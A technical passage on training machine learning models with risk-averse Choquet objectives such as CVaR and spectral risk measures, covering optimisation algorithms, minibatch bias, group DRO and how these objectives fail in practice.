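CVaR is well suited to controlling caution with a single parameter, α, because its levels have a natural order. Raising α never lowers the objective for any loss profile, so a higher α always means more caution. Nearby levels also usually require similar predictions, so a network trained at a few levels can generalize to the rest.

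A second parameter is worthwhile if it controls something the first does not. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) has one parameter for caution about bad outcomes under a known distribution and another for the size of the set of plausible distributions. In the mixture of mean and CVaR, the user could set both the CVaR level and the weight on the mean. Yoo, Park and Woo (2024), in *Risk-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, go further and train an agent to adapt to a range of risk measures. They report that its performance in locomotion, finance and self-driving tasks is comparable to that of agents trained separately for each measure.

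A general capacity has too many values for a user to set. For ten environments, the 55 weights of the submodular 2-additive form are more manageable, and a network could take them as inputs. Training would have to cover the capacities that users might want. Drawing the weights uniformly would not do this, because the chance that a particular weight exceeds 0.5 is 0.5⁵⁴, about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. The developer would have to deliberately include capacities with a few large weights.

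Users would also need help describing their capacity. They could compare pairs of loss profiles, as in the last section, and a program could fit a capacity to the answers and feed it to the model. Users would see the effect of each answer immediately, without waiting for another training run.

Users who can choose the capacity might favour the environments that are easiest to learn, a risk that CVaR avoids. Singh and colleagues decided against letting users assign any weight to each environment partly for this reason. Requiring submodularity does not stop users from favouring easy environments, since every additive capacity is submodular. A developer could prevent it by accepting only capacities that give every set of environments a value at least as large as the fraction of environments it contains. Users could then still choose where to add caution, but the objective would never be lower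 than the mean loss.

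## Training a model on a Choquet objective

No matter who chooses the capacity, training must minimise the resulting integral. Its gradient is easy to compute from all the losses but hard to estimate from a few, because an item's weight depends on how its loss ranks among all the others.

### The sorting subgradient

Let θ stand for the model's parameters. One training step works as follows:

1. Compute the loss ℓᵢ(θ) of every item.
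2. Sort the losses from largest to smallest.
3. Read each item's weight wᵢ off the capacity, as when computing the integral.
4. Compute g = Σ wᵢ∇ℓᵢ(θ), the weighted sum of the items' gradients, and move θ a small step against it.

Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures*, compute the gradient of a Choquet objective in four lines of code using PyTorch, a deep learning library. They compute the losses, sort them, multiply them by a fixed list of rank weights and use PyTorch to differentiate the result. PyTorch treats the order of the losses as fixed. This is correct unless two losses tie, because a small enough change in θ doesn't change their order.

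If every loss is convex in θ and the capacity is submodular, g is a subgradient. This means that the straight line (or plane) through the objective at θ with slope g never rises above the objective. For any other parameters θ′,

C(ℓ(θ′)) ≥ Σ wᵢℓᵢ(θ′) ≥ Σ wᵢ[ℓᵢ(θ) + ∇ℓᵢ(θ)·(θ′−θ)] = C(ℓ(θ)) + g·(θ′−θ)

The first inequality holds because the weights are in the core, and the integral is the worst case over the core. The second holds because each loss is convex and no weight is negative.

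At a tie, any order of the tied losses gives a valid subgradient. Mehta and colleagues pick one arbitrarily, as does *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives* (2026). But a valid subgradient can be nonzero even at the minimum, so it doesn't reliably show where to stop. In the earlier example, a model predicts a single number θ, and the losses on groups A and B are θ² and (1−θ)². The maximum loss is lowest at θ = 0.5, where the two losses tie. The subgradient there is 1 or −1, depending on the order, and the average of the two is 0. Gradient descent with a constant step size of 0.1 ends up jumping between about 0.44 and 0.56. Shrinking the steps or averaging the successive values of θ solves this. Ties are common when the items are groups, because training lowers the worst group's loss until it equals another group's.

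A training step over all n items computes n losses and n gradients and sorts the losses, which takes about n log n operations. If the capacity comes from a distortion function, the rank weights are the same at every step, so the program computes them once. With any other capacity, the program must evaluate the capacity n times per step, once for the set of the k largest losses for each k from 1 to n. If one evaluation takes a millisecond, 10,000 items add ten seconds to every step.

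The capacity's structure often makes this extra computation unnecessary. For the Jaccard loss, a program can keep running counts of missed and wrongly added pixels. For a set-cover capacity, it can go through the sorted groups and assign the size of each consequence to the first group that triggers it. The pairwise form from the section on group-dependent capacities uses only the larger loss in each pair, so it needs no sorting.

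### Small batches change the objective

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train large models, computes each step from a small random batch of examples. This works well for the mean because the mean gradient of a random batch equals, on average, the mean gradient over all the examples. Most other Choquet integrals lack this property, so SGD does not work well for them.

The objective CVaR at level 0.75 is the average of the worst quarter of the losses. For a dataset of four examples with losses of 1, 2, 3 and 10, it is 10. In a batch of two, the worst quarter is half an example, so CVaR equals the larger loss. The six possible batches give 2, 3, 10, 3, 10 and 10, which average 6.33.

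| Batch size | Average result over all batches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 6.33 |
| 3 | 8.25 |
| 4 | 10.00 |

With batches of one, training reduces to empirical risk minimization (ERM). With batches of two, losses of 10, 3 and 2 get average weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, whereas the intended objective puts all the weight on the loss of 10.

Small-batch training still minimises a Choquet integral, because an average of Choquet integrals is itself a Choquet integral, but the capacity is less cautious. For CVaR at level 0.9 on a large dataset, a model that fails completely on exactly a tenth of the examples should score 1. Its average score is 0.65 with batches of 10, 0.88 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. The shortfall is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size.

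Longer training does not remove the bias that comes from using minibatches. Mehta and colleagues bound the final error of SGD by the sum of two terms, and only the first shrinks with the number of steps. The second is proportional to (n−m)/n, where m is the batch size and n is the number of examples in the dataset. For a batch of 64 from 10,000 examples, this factor is 0.994. The bound is pessimistic because the bias depends mostly on the size of the batch, not its share of the data. *DRAGO* (Mehta, Diakonikolas and Harchaoui, 2024) cites a result by Levy and colleagues that batches of a size proportional to 1/ε² are enough to reach an error of ε, however large the dataset.

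When the items are groups, the bias is in the opposite direction. Suppose two groups each have a zero-one loss of 0.5, and each batch contains four examples from each group. The larger of the two batch means is 0.64 on average, because noise makes one group look worse in about 73% of batches. The weights then depend on this noise, and the gradient shifts between the groups from one batch to the next.

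### Capacities that small samples can handle exactly

For some distortion functions, a different rule removes the bias. Under the quadratic φ(t) = 1 − (1−t)², the objective is the expected value of the larger of two randomly drawn losses. Training can draw two examples with replacement and use the gradient of the one with the larger loss. For the four losses above, the expected result is 5.75, which equals the integral. Applying the rank weights for two items, 0.75 and 0.25, to random pairs would give 5.17 on average.

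Cao, Hu and Hu (2026) show in *Estimation, Sensitivity Analysis, and Optimization of Distortion Risk Measures via Simulation* that a fixed number of draws and a fixed list of quantiles can give an unbiased estimate of the objective if and only if φ is piecewise polynomial. The number of draws needed is at most the highest degree of the pieces, or one if every piece is constant. The family φ(t) = 1 − (1−t)ᵐ needs m draws. For CVaR, φ has two linear pieces, so it needs one draw and one quantile.

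In training, the sorting-free formula for CVaR from the section on distortion functions supplies that quantile. For a fixed threshold c, its value is c plus 1/(1−α) times the mean excess over c. Small batches estimate this value without bias because the excess is averaged in the ordinary way. With c = 3, the three pairs that contain the loss of 10 give 17 and the other three give 3, for an average of 10. The optimiser updates c along with the model. A mixture of several CVaRs needs a separate threshold for each, except for the mean, which needs none. The model's gradient is noisy at high levels because only examples with losses above c contribute to it. At level 0.99, these are only about 1% of the examples, and each contributes 100 times its usual gradient.

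The method of Cao and colleagues is for simulators that return only a number, such as the loss of a portfolio or a supply chain. It estimates gradients by running the simulator at slightly different parameters. If the objective is strongly convex, the typical error in the parameters falls almost as fast as k^(−1/4), where k is the number of steps. In *Stochastic Approximation Methods for Distortion Risk Measure Optimization*, Jiang, Heidergott and colleagues (2025) instead track many quantiles on a grid. They prove a rate of k^(−2/3) for smooth distortion functions and k^(−4/7) for a version of the method that also handles jumps.

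These rates depend on different assumptions, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Cao and colleagues avoid grid error and report that their method was more accurate and faster than grid-based methods in their experiments. It is probably the better choice for simulators when φ is piecewise polynomial. A neural network supplies exact gradients, so it can use the same random draws without the extra simulator runs.

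### Reusing a recent ranking

Another remedy is to rank the full dataset only occasionally. LSVRG, the method that Mehta and colleagues proposed in 2022 for spectral risk measures, alternates between two operations:

- Refresh: compute all n losses, sort them and fix the weights wᵢ. Store the current parameters θ̄ and the full weighted gradient ḡ at that point.
- Step: draw one example i at random and move θ against n·wᵢ∇ℓᵢ(θ) − n·wᵢ∇ℓᵢ(θ̄) + ḡ, plus the gradient of a penalty (μ/2)‖θ‖² on large parameters.

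The first term of the step equals the weighted gradient on average, but it varies greatly from one example to the next. The other two terms cancel on average. They remove most of the variation near θ̄, where the two gradients of example i are almost equal.

Each step takes two gradients, and each refresh takes n gradients and a sort. With a refresh every n steps, a full cycle takes 3n gradients. The only extra memory is for the n weights, one copy of the parameters and one gradient.

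The convergence proof assumes that the losses are convex, that μ is positive, and that the losses and their gradients change at rates of at most G and L. It also covers only a smoothed version of the objective, in which the weights maximise

Σ wᵢℓᵢ − (ν/2) · Σ (wᵢ − 1/n)²

over the core. The penalty keeps the weights from jumping at ties. If ν ≥ 4nG²/μ, the expected distance from the best parameters halves in every cycle of 4(n + 8κ) steps, where κ = n·w_max·L/μ + 1 and w_max is the largest weight. This is linear convergence, meaning that each further digit of accuracy takes the same number of steps.

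That much smoothing can almost turn the objective into the mean loss. With 10,000 examples, G = 1 and μ = 1/10,000, an example whose loss is 1 above the mean gets only 0.0025% more weight than under ERM. The experiments omit the smoothing, so they are better evidence for LSVRG than the theorem is.

On four small regression tasks with linear models, LSVRG converged linearly for the mean, the quadratic φ and an exponential weighting, and was usually much faster than SGD with batches of 64. For CVaR at level 0.5, it was no faster than SGD. The ranking of the losses was still changing after 64 passes for CVaR, but settled for the other objectives. CVaR's weights drop from 2/n to 0 at the median, so examples near the median keep entering and leaving the objective.

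Mehta and colleagues also trained the last layer of an image classifier on 20,000 wildlife photographs from iWildCam. SGD failed to converge. LSVRG's weights became outdated too quickly, so it worked only after they shortened its cycle from n steps to 100. The CVaR model had lower test losses than ERM only above about the 95th percentile, and generally had higher losses below that. The quadratic and exponential objectives generally improved on ERM throughout the distribution, which is another reason to prefer a smooth φ to pure CVaR.

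### Successors to LSVRG

Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction*, addressed the outdated weights with a method called Prospect. It keeps a table of the latest known loss, gradient and weight of every example. At every step, it updates one entry and recomputes the weights. Prospect has a single step size to tune and converges linearly for any positive ν. If all the losses differ at the optimum, a small enough ν does not change the optimum. Recomputing the weights takes about n operations per step, and the table needs memory for n gradients.

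Prospect converged at least as fast as LSVRG on five regression datasets, and on some needed less than half as many passes through the data. It also converged on a hospital readmission task where LSVRG did not. But optimising the objective more accurately did not always make a model fairer. When predicting incomes from census data, SGD stopped far from the optimum of the CVaR objective, yet its predictions differed less between racial groups than Prospect's did.

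With little or no smoothing, ties are again a problem. Ge and Jiang (2024), in *SOREL*, prove convergence for the original objective by limiting how far the weights move in each update. Their algorithm alternates between raising the weights of high-loss examples, with a penalty on the distance from the previous weights, and improving the model for those fixed weights with steps like LSVRG's. The expected squared distance to the optimum falls below ε after a number of passes roughly proportional to 1/√ε, which is the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor.

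In experiments on the same five regression datasets, SOREL reached the optimum in every setting, but LSVRG and Prospect often did not. On the largest dataset, Prospect needed fewer passes but more computing time.

DRAGO accepts any closed convex set of weights, including the core of a submodular capacity that depends on which items fail. It works on batches and converges linearly when ν is positive. Mehta and colleagues report that its complexity bound is the best among methods for such penalised objectives. The program must maximise the penalised objective over the core quickly, which is easy for rank weights but may not be for other capacities.

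The newest of these methods, from *A Semismooth Newton Augmented Lagrangian Method for Sparse Spectral Risk Optimization* (2026), fits models in which most parameters are zero and uses the objective's curvature as well as its slope. It was faster than an older splitting method, but it covers only convex losses of a particular form.

SOREL is currently the best-supported choice for training a convex model on a spectral risk measure over individual examples. The evidence for it comes from small regression tasks, and Ge and Jiang did not compare it with DRAGO.

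### An adversary that learns the weights

With a submodular capacity, training is a game in which one player picks the model to lower the weighted loss and an adversary picks weights from the core to raise it. Sorting the current losses gives the adversary's best response. If the adversary instead updates its weights gradually, it needs only a few losses per step, because the weights retain information from earlier steps.

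Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, use this idea when the items are m groups. In their algorithm GDRO-EXP3, the adversary starts with equal weights q on all groups. Each step then does the following:

1. Sample a group i with probability qᵢ, and one example from that group.
2. Update the model with the ordinary gradient of that example's loss ℓ.
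3. Multiply qᵢ by exp(ηℓ/qᵢ), where η is the adversary's step size, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.

Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, η is 0.1, and the algorithm samples the third group and finds a loss of 1. It multiplies that group's weight by exp(0.1 × 1 / 0.2) = exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65, then rescales the weights to 0.44, 0.27 and 0.29. Dividing the loss by the group's weight qᵢ compensates for sampling low-weight groups less often. Both players' gradient estimates are unbiased because no step takes the maximum of noisy group means.

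If the losses are convex in θ and lie between 0 and M, the average of the models over T steps has an expected excess worst-group loss of at most

√2 · √(G²D² + 2M²·m·log m) / √T

where G bounds the slope of the losses and D is the diameter of the set of allowed parameters. A variant, GDRO-TINF, replaces 2 log m with 4 by updating the weights in a slightly more complicated way. With GD = 1, M = 1 and six groups, GDRO-TINF needs at most 20,000 examples to bring the excess below 0.05. Soma and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on its rate by more than a constant factor. The earlier algorithm by Sagawa and colleagues, which samples groups uniformly, has a bound larger by a factor of about √m.

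Soma and colleagues compared the three algorithms on Adult, with six groups defined by race and sex, and on synthetic data with 10, 50 and 100 groups. Both new algorithms converged faster than the older one, and the gap grew with the number of groups. GDRO-EXP3 did best on the synthetic data, even though its bound is worse for that many groups. The results of its basic version vary a lot between runs, so the researchers used a more stable version.

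The same approach works for Soma and colleagues' weighted ranking of group losses, Σ αₖL₍ₖ₎, where L₍ₖ₎ is the k-th largest group loss and the weights αₖ never increase with k. This sum is the Choquet integral of the group losses for a submodular capacity that depends only on how many groups a set contains. The adversary may assign the weights to the groups in any order, or average several such assignments. After each update, the algorithm replaces q with the closest allowed weights, which takes about m log m operations. The bound is the same as for GDRO-TINF.

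The general version of the algorithm allows other convex sets of weights, but assumes that each set includes equal weights. The earlier capacity for two kinds of noise and one kind of blur violates this assumption because it limits the two noise groups to a combined weight of 0.6, while equal weights would give them 0.67. With this capacity, the adversary would have to start elsewhere in the core, and the bound would need adjusting.

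When there are many groups, the method in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration* (Carmon and Hausler, 2022) may need fewer loss and gradient evaluations than the game. It solves group DRO through a series of problems, each restricted to a small region of parameter space. For N examples, M groups and accuracy ε, it needs about Nε^(−2/3) + ε^(−2) evaluations, compared with Mε^(−2) for the game and Nε^(−2) for full subgradient steps. With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, it needs fewer evaluations than the game once there are more than about 20 groups. This comparison is theoretical, and the game is much simpler to program.

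| Situation | Method to try first | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Convex model, spectral risk over examples | SOREL | Evidence from small regression tasks |
| Convex model, other submodular capacity | DRAGO | Needs fast optimisation over the core |
| Convex model, predefined groups | GDRO-EXP3 or GDRO-TINF | Two step sizes to tune |
| Simulator that returns only a number | Cao and colleagues' method | Slow when each run is expensive |
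| Deep network | Large batches or CVaR thresholds | No guarantee of a global optimum |

### Training without submodularity

If the capacity is not submodular, sorting the losses still gives the correct weighted gradient wherever no losses tie, because the integral is a weighted sum with locally fixed weights there. But the objective is no longer convex in the losses, so the gradient gives no information about the objective at distant parameters. For example, replacing the maximum of θ² and (1−θ)² with their minimum turns the tie at 0.5 into a peak. Small gradient steps then lead to 0 from any start below 0.5 and to 1 from any start above it.

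The game also fails, because the integral is no longer the worst case over the core. Letting the adversary reorder the rank weights does not solve this. The median of three group losses, for example, has weights 0, 1 and 0. An adversary who could reorder them would always put the 1 on the largest loss, so training would minimise the maximum instead of the median.

One way to handle a nonconvex Choquet objective is to write it as a difference of two convex functions. For example, the median of three losses is the sum of the two largest minus the largest. If the losses are convex, an algorithm can replace the subtracted part with its tangent at the current parameters, minimise the resulting convex function and repeat. The objective never rises, but the result depends on the starting point. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Loss Minimization* (2023) notes that earlier work used this technique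 for averages over a range of ranks, and proposes a framework that covers both spectral risk measures and nonconvex rank weights.

*Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics* (Pachal, Maniyar and Prashanth, 2025) proves that its reinforcement learning algorithm finds an approximate second-order stationary point, where the slope is close to zero and no direction offers a substantial improvement through curvature. This guarantee rules out most saddle points but not poor local optima. The proof requires φ to have three bounded derivatives, which excludes quantiles and even CVaR.

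A training method with only local guarantees can still perform well. Mehta and colleagues grouped 1,000 images each of handwritten 1s and 3s into two clusters, with 125 images of every other digit included as outliers. SGD assigned 97.8% of test images correctly with weights that decrease as the loss grows, compared with 96.3% with equal weights.

### A short recipe

For a deep network and a submodular capacity, the following is a reasonable start:

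1. Train with ERM first. A new network's losses mostly reflect its random starting point, so their ranking says little about which items are hard. Then move the weight gradually from the mean to the chosen objective.
2. Use the full dataset for each step if possible. To save memory, compute all the losses without gradients, derive the weights, and then add up the weighted gradients in small chunks. Under CVaR at level 0.9, nine in ten examples have zero weight and need no gradient.
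3. Otherwise, use batches with at least dozens of examples in the tail, or use CVaR thresholds. For groups, sample the same number of examples from each and average the group losses over recent batches before ranking them.
4. If the weights keep jumping between tied items, smooth the sort with the penalty above. For the maximum of two group losses and ν = 0.5, the weight on A is 0.5 + ℓ_A − ℓ_B, cut off at 0 and 1. In the example with θ² and (1−θ)², a constant step size of 0.1 then leads to 0.5. A smaller ν stays closer to the true objective but needs smaller steps.

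Several quantities are worth logging throughout training, most importantly the exact, unsmoothed objective on the full training set, because batch values can be far too low or too high. The mean and the largest loss show how much one worsens as the other improves. The number of items that effectively determine the gradient is 1/Σwᵢ², which is 2.6 for weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The share of items whose weight changes noticeably between two full rankings shows whether the ranking is refreshed often enough.

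For a convex model, minimising the weighted average loss under any fixed weights in the core gives a lower bound on the best achievable objective, which limits how much the current model can still improve. For example, with weights of 0.5 each on the losses θ² and (1−θ)², the lowest weighted average is 0.25. The maximum loss at θ = 0.5 is also 0.25, so no model can have a lower maximum loss.

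## How these objectives fail in practice and how to detect it

A Choquet objective can fall steadily during training and still produce a model that is no better than one trained by ERM. A developer can check for several common causes: wrong labels, a network that fits its training data perfectly, a classification task in which the capacity makes no difference, and too little data in the tail.

### Wrong labels

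Once a model has learned the main patterns in the data, mislabelled examples tend to have the largest losses, because the model predicts the correct label and the recorded one is different. If 2% of the labels are wrong and those examples have the largest losses, a distortion function φ gives them a combined weight of φ(0.02).

| Objective | Weight on the mislabelled 2% |
|---|---|
| Mean | 2% |
| Quadratic φ | 4% |
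| φ(t) = √t | 14% |
| CVaR at level 0.95 | 40% |
| CVaR at level 0.98 | 100% |

Hu, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *Sum of Ranked Range Loss for Supervised Learning*, propose leaving out the largest losses. Their average of ranked range drops the m largest and averages the next k − m:

(ℓₘ₊₁ + … + ℓₖ) / (k − m)

For losses of 2.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with m = 1 and k = 3, the result is 0.35, the average of 0.4 and 0.3. If the loss of 2.0 rose to 100, the result would still be 0.35, but the average of the three largest losses would rise from 0.9 to 33.6.

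This is a Choquet integral whose capacity depends only on the number of items in a set. Sets of up to m items have capacity 0, sets of k or more have capacity 1, and each item after the mth, up to the kth, adds 1/(k − m). With m = 1 and k = 3, the first item adds nothing and the second adds 0.5, so the capacity is not submodular and the objective is not convex. Hu and colleagues therefore train it as a difference of two convex functions, the method described for the median in the last section.

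They tested the idea with linear classifiers on five small datasets, choosing k and m on validation data. The table shows error rates with the logistic loss, averaged over ten random splits.

| Dataset | Examples | Maximum | Mean | CVaR | Average of ranked range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 432 | 22.4% | 20.5% | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| Australian | 690 | 19.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 11.4% |
| Titanic | 2,201 | 26.5% | 22.8% | 22.4% | 21.7% |
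| Splice | 3,175 | 23.6% | 17.3% | 16.1% | 15.6% |
| Phoneme | 5,404 | 28.7% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 22.0% |

The ranked range clearly outperforms CVaR on Monk and Phoneme, but on the other three datasets its gain is smaller than the standard deviation across splits. It also had one more parameter to tune than CVaR.

Hu and colleagues replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels on 50,000 MNIST images with random wrong ones. Training on the mean loss gave test accuracies of 89.7%, 88.7% and 87.8%, while training on the average of ranked range gave 92.4%, 92.3% and 91.9%.

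The method needs a value for m, and developers rarely know how many of their labels are wrong. In the MNIST test, the algorithm estimated m from 10,000 validation images with clean labels. It first trained on the mean loss, then dropped every training example whose loss was more than one standard deviation above the mean validation loss. With 10,000 wrong labels, it dropped about 11,700 examples, so at least 1,700 of them had correct labels. These were the correctly labeled examples with the highest losses, which a cautious objective should normally protect.

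The same procedure set the lower cut-off two standard deviations below the mean validation loss. Losses are never negative, so this cut-off was probably below zero and excluded nothing. That would explain why CVaR, which used the same cut-off, stayed within 0.2 points of the mean objective. If so, the gain on MNIST came entirely from dropping large losses rather than from emphasising moderately large ones.

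Dropping losses can also defeat the purpose of a robust objective. The rarest group in Waterbirds makes up 1.2% of the training images. If m is 2% of the dataset, a model that misclassifies that whole group and gets everything else right has an average zero-one loss of zero after the drop. It is probably safer to drop the largest 2% of losses within each group and then apply a submodular capacity to the group averages. The rarest group would then lose only one of its 56 images. This nested version is an untested suggestion.

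To detect whether the objective is giving too much weight to mislabeled examples, a developer can take the 100 training examples with the most weight late in training and 100 random ones, and check their labels by hand. If 40 labels in the first group and 2 in the second are wrong, the objective is mostly amplifying noise. If checking by hand is impractical, the developer can flip 1% of the labels at random, train again and measure how much weight the flipped examples receive.

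### Perfect fit

Large networks can often bring every training loss close to zero. When all the losses are zero, their Choquet integral is zero under every capacity, so a network that fits the training data perfectly minimizes all the objectives in the earlier sections. Many parameter settings may fit the data perfectly, and the capacity may have no influence on which of them training reaches.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for several kinds of model. The results cover every method that weights the examples at each step and moves the parameters against the weighted gradient. The weights may change between steps, so these methods include ERM, group DRO and full-batch training on a Choquet objective.

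The simplest case is a linear model with squared error and more parameters than examples. The gradient of each example's loss is a multiple of its input vector, so every step is a linear combination of the input vectors, however the examples are weighted. Suppose the only example has input (1, 1) and target 2, and training starts at (0, 0). The parameters can move only along the diagonal, so they end at (1, 1), although (2, 0) would fit equally well. With several linearly independent inputs, training can still reach only one perfect fit. Any weighting that brings the training loss to zero therefore ends at the same parameters as ERM.

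This result covers every Choquet objective, including CVaR, as long as the training loss goes to zero. The theorem for neural networks applies only to very wide networks trained with squared error, and its proof assumes that each example's weight settles at a positive value. But CVaR gives many examples no weight, and under most other capacities the weights can keep changing as the ranking of the losses changes.

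With the logistic loss, a perfect classifier's loss approaches zero as its parameters grow without limit, so only their direction matters. For linear classifiers with linearly independent inputs, Zhai and colleagues prove that if the training loss goes to zero and this direction converges, it converges to the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. Their proof requires every example's weight to stay above some positive minimum. The mixture of mean and CVaR meets this condition, since each weight is at least β/n, but pure CVaR does not.

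Experiments with deep networks agree with the theory. Zhai and colleagues report that group DRO without regularisation eventually fell to the same low test performance as ERM in experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. They also cite Byrd and Lipton, who found that the effect of fixed example weights fades as training continues. The large gain from group DRO on CelebA described in the first section came from runs with early stopping.

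Regularisation helps only if it clearly raises the training loss. For wide networks with squared error and a penalty on the distance from the starting parameters, Zhai and colleagues prove that if the training loss stays below ε, predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most a constant times √ε. They illustrate this with a linear model and six MNIST images. ERM, equal group weights and group DRO all reached the same parameters when the penalty weight was 0 or 0.1. When it was 10, the training losses stayed above zero and the parameters differed.

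The theory assumes extremely wide or linear models and unlimited training time, so ordinary networks may behave differently. The warning signs are still easy to spot in a training log. The mean and largest training losses are both near zero, and accuracy on the rarest group is close to 100% on training data but far lower on test data.

The simplest remedy is to stop training when worst-group validation accuracy peaks, or to regularise enough that the training losses stay different from one another. More data or better pretraining can also help, because the examples and starting parameters determine which perfect fit training reaches. For classifiers, Zhai and colleagues suggest changing the loss to give small groups wider margins. Dividing each class's scores by a class-specific constant changes the final solution, whereas adding one changes only the path training takes.

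### Classifiers that stay the same

A cautious objective can also leave a classifier unchanged even when the fit is far from perfect. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove this for DRO over f-divergence balls (including KL and chi-square balls) with zero-one loss. Worst-case error ranks classifiers in the same order as ordinary error, except that all classifiers whose worst-case error reaches 1 are tied.

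These balls do not give Choquet integrals, but the same conclusion holds for every distortion function, and the proof is shorter. When all losses are 0 or 1, the integral is the capacity of the set of errors, which is φ(error rate). For example, CVaR at level 0.9 is 0.3 for a classifier with 3% errors, 0.5 for one with 5%, and 1 for any with 10% or more. A developer who selects hyperparameters by the CVaR of validation errors will therefore select the most accurate model, apart from ties.

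Training normally uses a smooth loss such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case, assuming that the model can represent any function, the training distribution is fully known, the divergence is differentiable, and the loss is of a standard type. Under these strong conditions, the DRO objective has a solution that predicts the most likely label for every input under the training distribution, as ERM does.

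With two classes, this also extends to every distortion function φ, concave or not. If 70% of the labels for an input are positive, a negative prediction incurs the larger of its two possible losses in 70% of cases. Switching to a positive prediction with the same confidence reduces this to 30%. The share of losses above any threshold then falls or stays the same, and so does the integral.

Real models cannot represent every function, so a cautious objective can change the model that training produces. Hu and colleagues prove in their third theorem that, for models with a single numerical output, every stationary point of the DRO objective is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, one that penalizes large errors more heavily. The same holds for a spectral risk measure if no two losses are equal at that point, because its weights never fall as the loss rises. The resulting classifier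 is more sensitive to outliers but not necessarily more accurate after a distribution shift. Regression differs because the training loss is often also the measure used to judge the model in practice.

These results do not apply when the losses are combined by group. Suppose 90% of the data belong to group A and 10% to group B. One classifier has error rates of 5% on A and 40% on B, and another has 10% on both. The first has a lower overall error rate, 8.5% against 10%, but the second has a much lower maximum group error rate. The results also do not apply to a capacity on individual examples if it depends on which examples are misclassified, not only on how many.

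Hu and colleagues compared ERM with DRO over examples and DRO over groups, using linear models and a KL ball. They also measured the worst-case error when the mix of groups shifts within the same ball. The table shows averages over 50 random splits.

| Dataset and groups | Ordinary error: ERM | DRO over examples | DRO over groups | Worst-case error: ERM | DRO over examples | DRO over groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
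| Adult, by class | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Letters, by class | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| Satellite images, by class | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
| Newsgroups, by subcategory | 19.0% | 20.6% | 23.3% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 31.1% |

In the twelve comparisons, DRO over groups had a lower worst-case error than ERM in eleven, and DRO over examples in only two. This measure favours DRO over groups, which was trained to minimise nearly the same quantity. The failure of DRO over examples is more informative, because that method often raised both kinds of error.

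A developer can detect an unchanged classifier by counting the test examples on which the cautious model and the ERM model predict different labels. If they disagree no more often than two ERM models trained with different random seeds, the capacity has probably had no real effect.

### Too little data in the tail

CVaR at level 0.95 on 200 examples is the average of the ten largest losses. If those ten have a standard deviation of s, the sampling error is roughly 0.32s, without counting uncertainty about where the tail begins. The mean of all 200 losses has a sampling error of about 0.07 times their standard deviation.

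For a single fixed model, Hu, Ying and colleagues bound the estimation error of the average of ranked range. If no losses are dropped, what remains is a bound for CVaR. For independent examples with losses between 0 and 1, the true CVaR exceeds the sample value by at most

√(5 · ln(3/δ) / k)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where k is the number of losses in the tail. For k = 10 and δ = 0.05, this is 1.43, which guarantees nothing because CVaR cannot exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 takes about 2,050 tail losses, or 41,000 examples at level 0.95.

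Training uses the sample to choose a model, so the developer needs a bound that holds for all candidate models at once, known as a uniform convergence bound. The definition of the integral gives such a bound for any concave φ with a finite slope φ′(0) at zero. For losses between 0 and 1, the objective is the area under φ(share of losses of at least t) as t goes from 0 to 1. If the sample share is within ε of the true share for every model and every t, the objective is within φ′(0) · ε of its true value for every model.

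The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives ε. With 200 examples and 95% probability, ε is 0.096 for one model and 0.163 for 1,000 candidate models.

| Objective | Slope at zero | Bound for one model | Bound for 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Quadratic φ | 2 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| CVaR at level 0.9 | 10 | 0.96 | 1.63 |
| CVaR at level 0.95 | 20 | 1.92 | 3.26 |

These bounds are pessimistic, but they show how quickly the amount of data needed grows as the objective becomes more cautious. Doubling the slope requires four times as many examples to keep the same bound.

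The argument requires independent examples from one distribution, bounded losses and a limited class of models. If the class is infinite, the sets of examples on which a model's loss exceeds a threshold must have a VC dimension that is small compared with the number of examples. A network that can fit arbitrary labels violates this condition, and its training objective can be zero however large its test losses are.

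When the items are groups, changing every group's loss by at most ε changes the Choquet integral by at most ε, whatever the capacity. The objective is therefore at least as accurate as the least accurate group mean, which can still be inaccurate if a group is small. For DRO over groups with linear models, Hu, Niu and colleagues prove that the parameter error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/4), where N is the number of examples. Halving that bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times at the usual rate of N^(−1/2).

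Group DRO can do worse than plain fine-tuning when some groups are small. *STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama language models to label messages between patients and clinicians, using 448 training messages and nine main categories, some of them rare. On the three smaller models, group DRO scored an average of 1.9 points below plain fine-tuning on the main categories and 1.6 points below on subcategories, on a 100-point scale. Fodeh and colleagues attribute this partly to noisy group weights. Their own method, which averages each group's loss over time and only raises weights, beat plain fine-tuning by an average of 1.1 points across all four models.

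A simple check is to resample the validation set with replacement several hundred times and recompute the objective for each candidate model. If the models' ranking often changes, the tail has too few examples to compare them reliably. The developer can then lower the CVaR level, put more weight on the mean or collect more data from the tail.

### Reweighting losses compared with changing inputs

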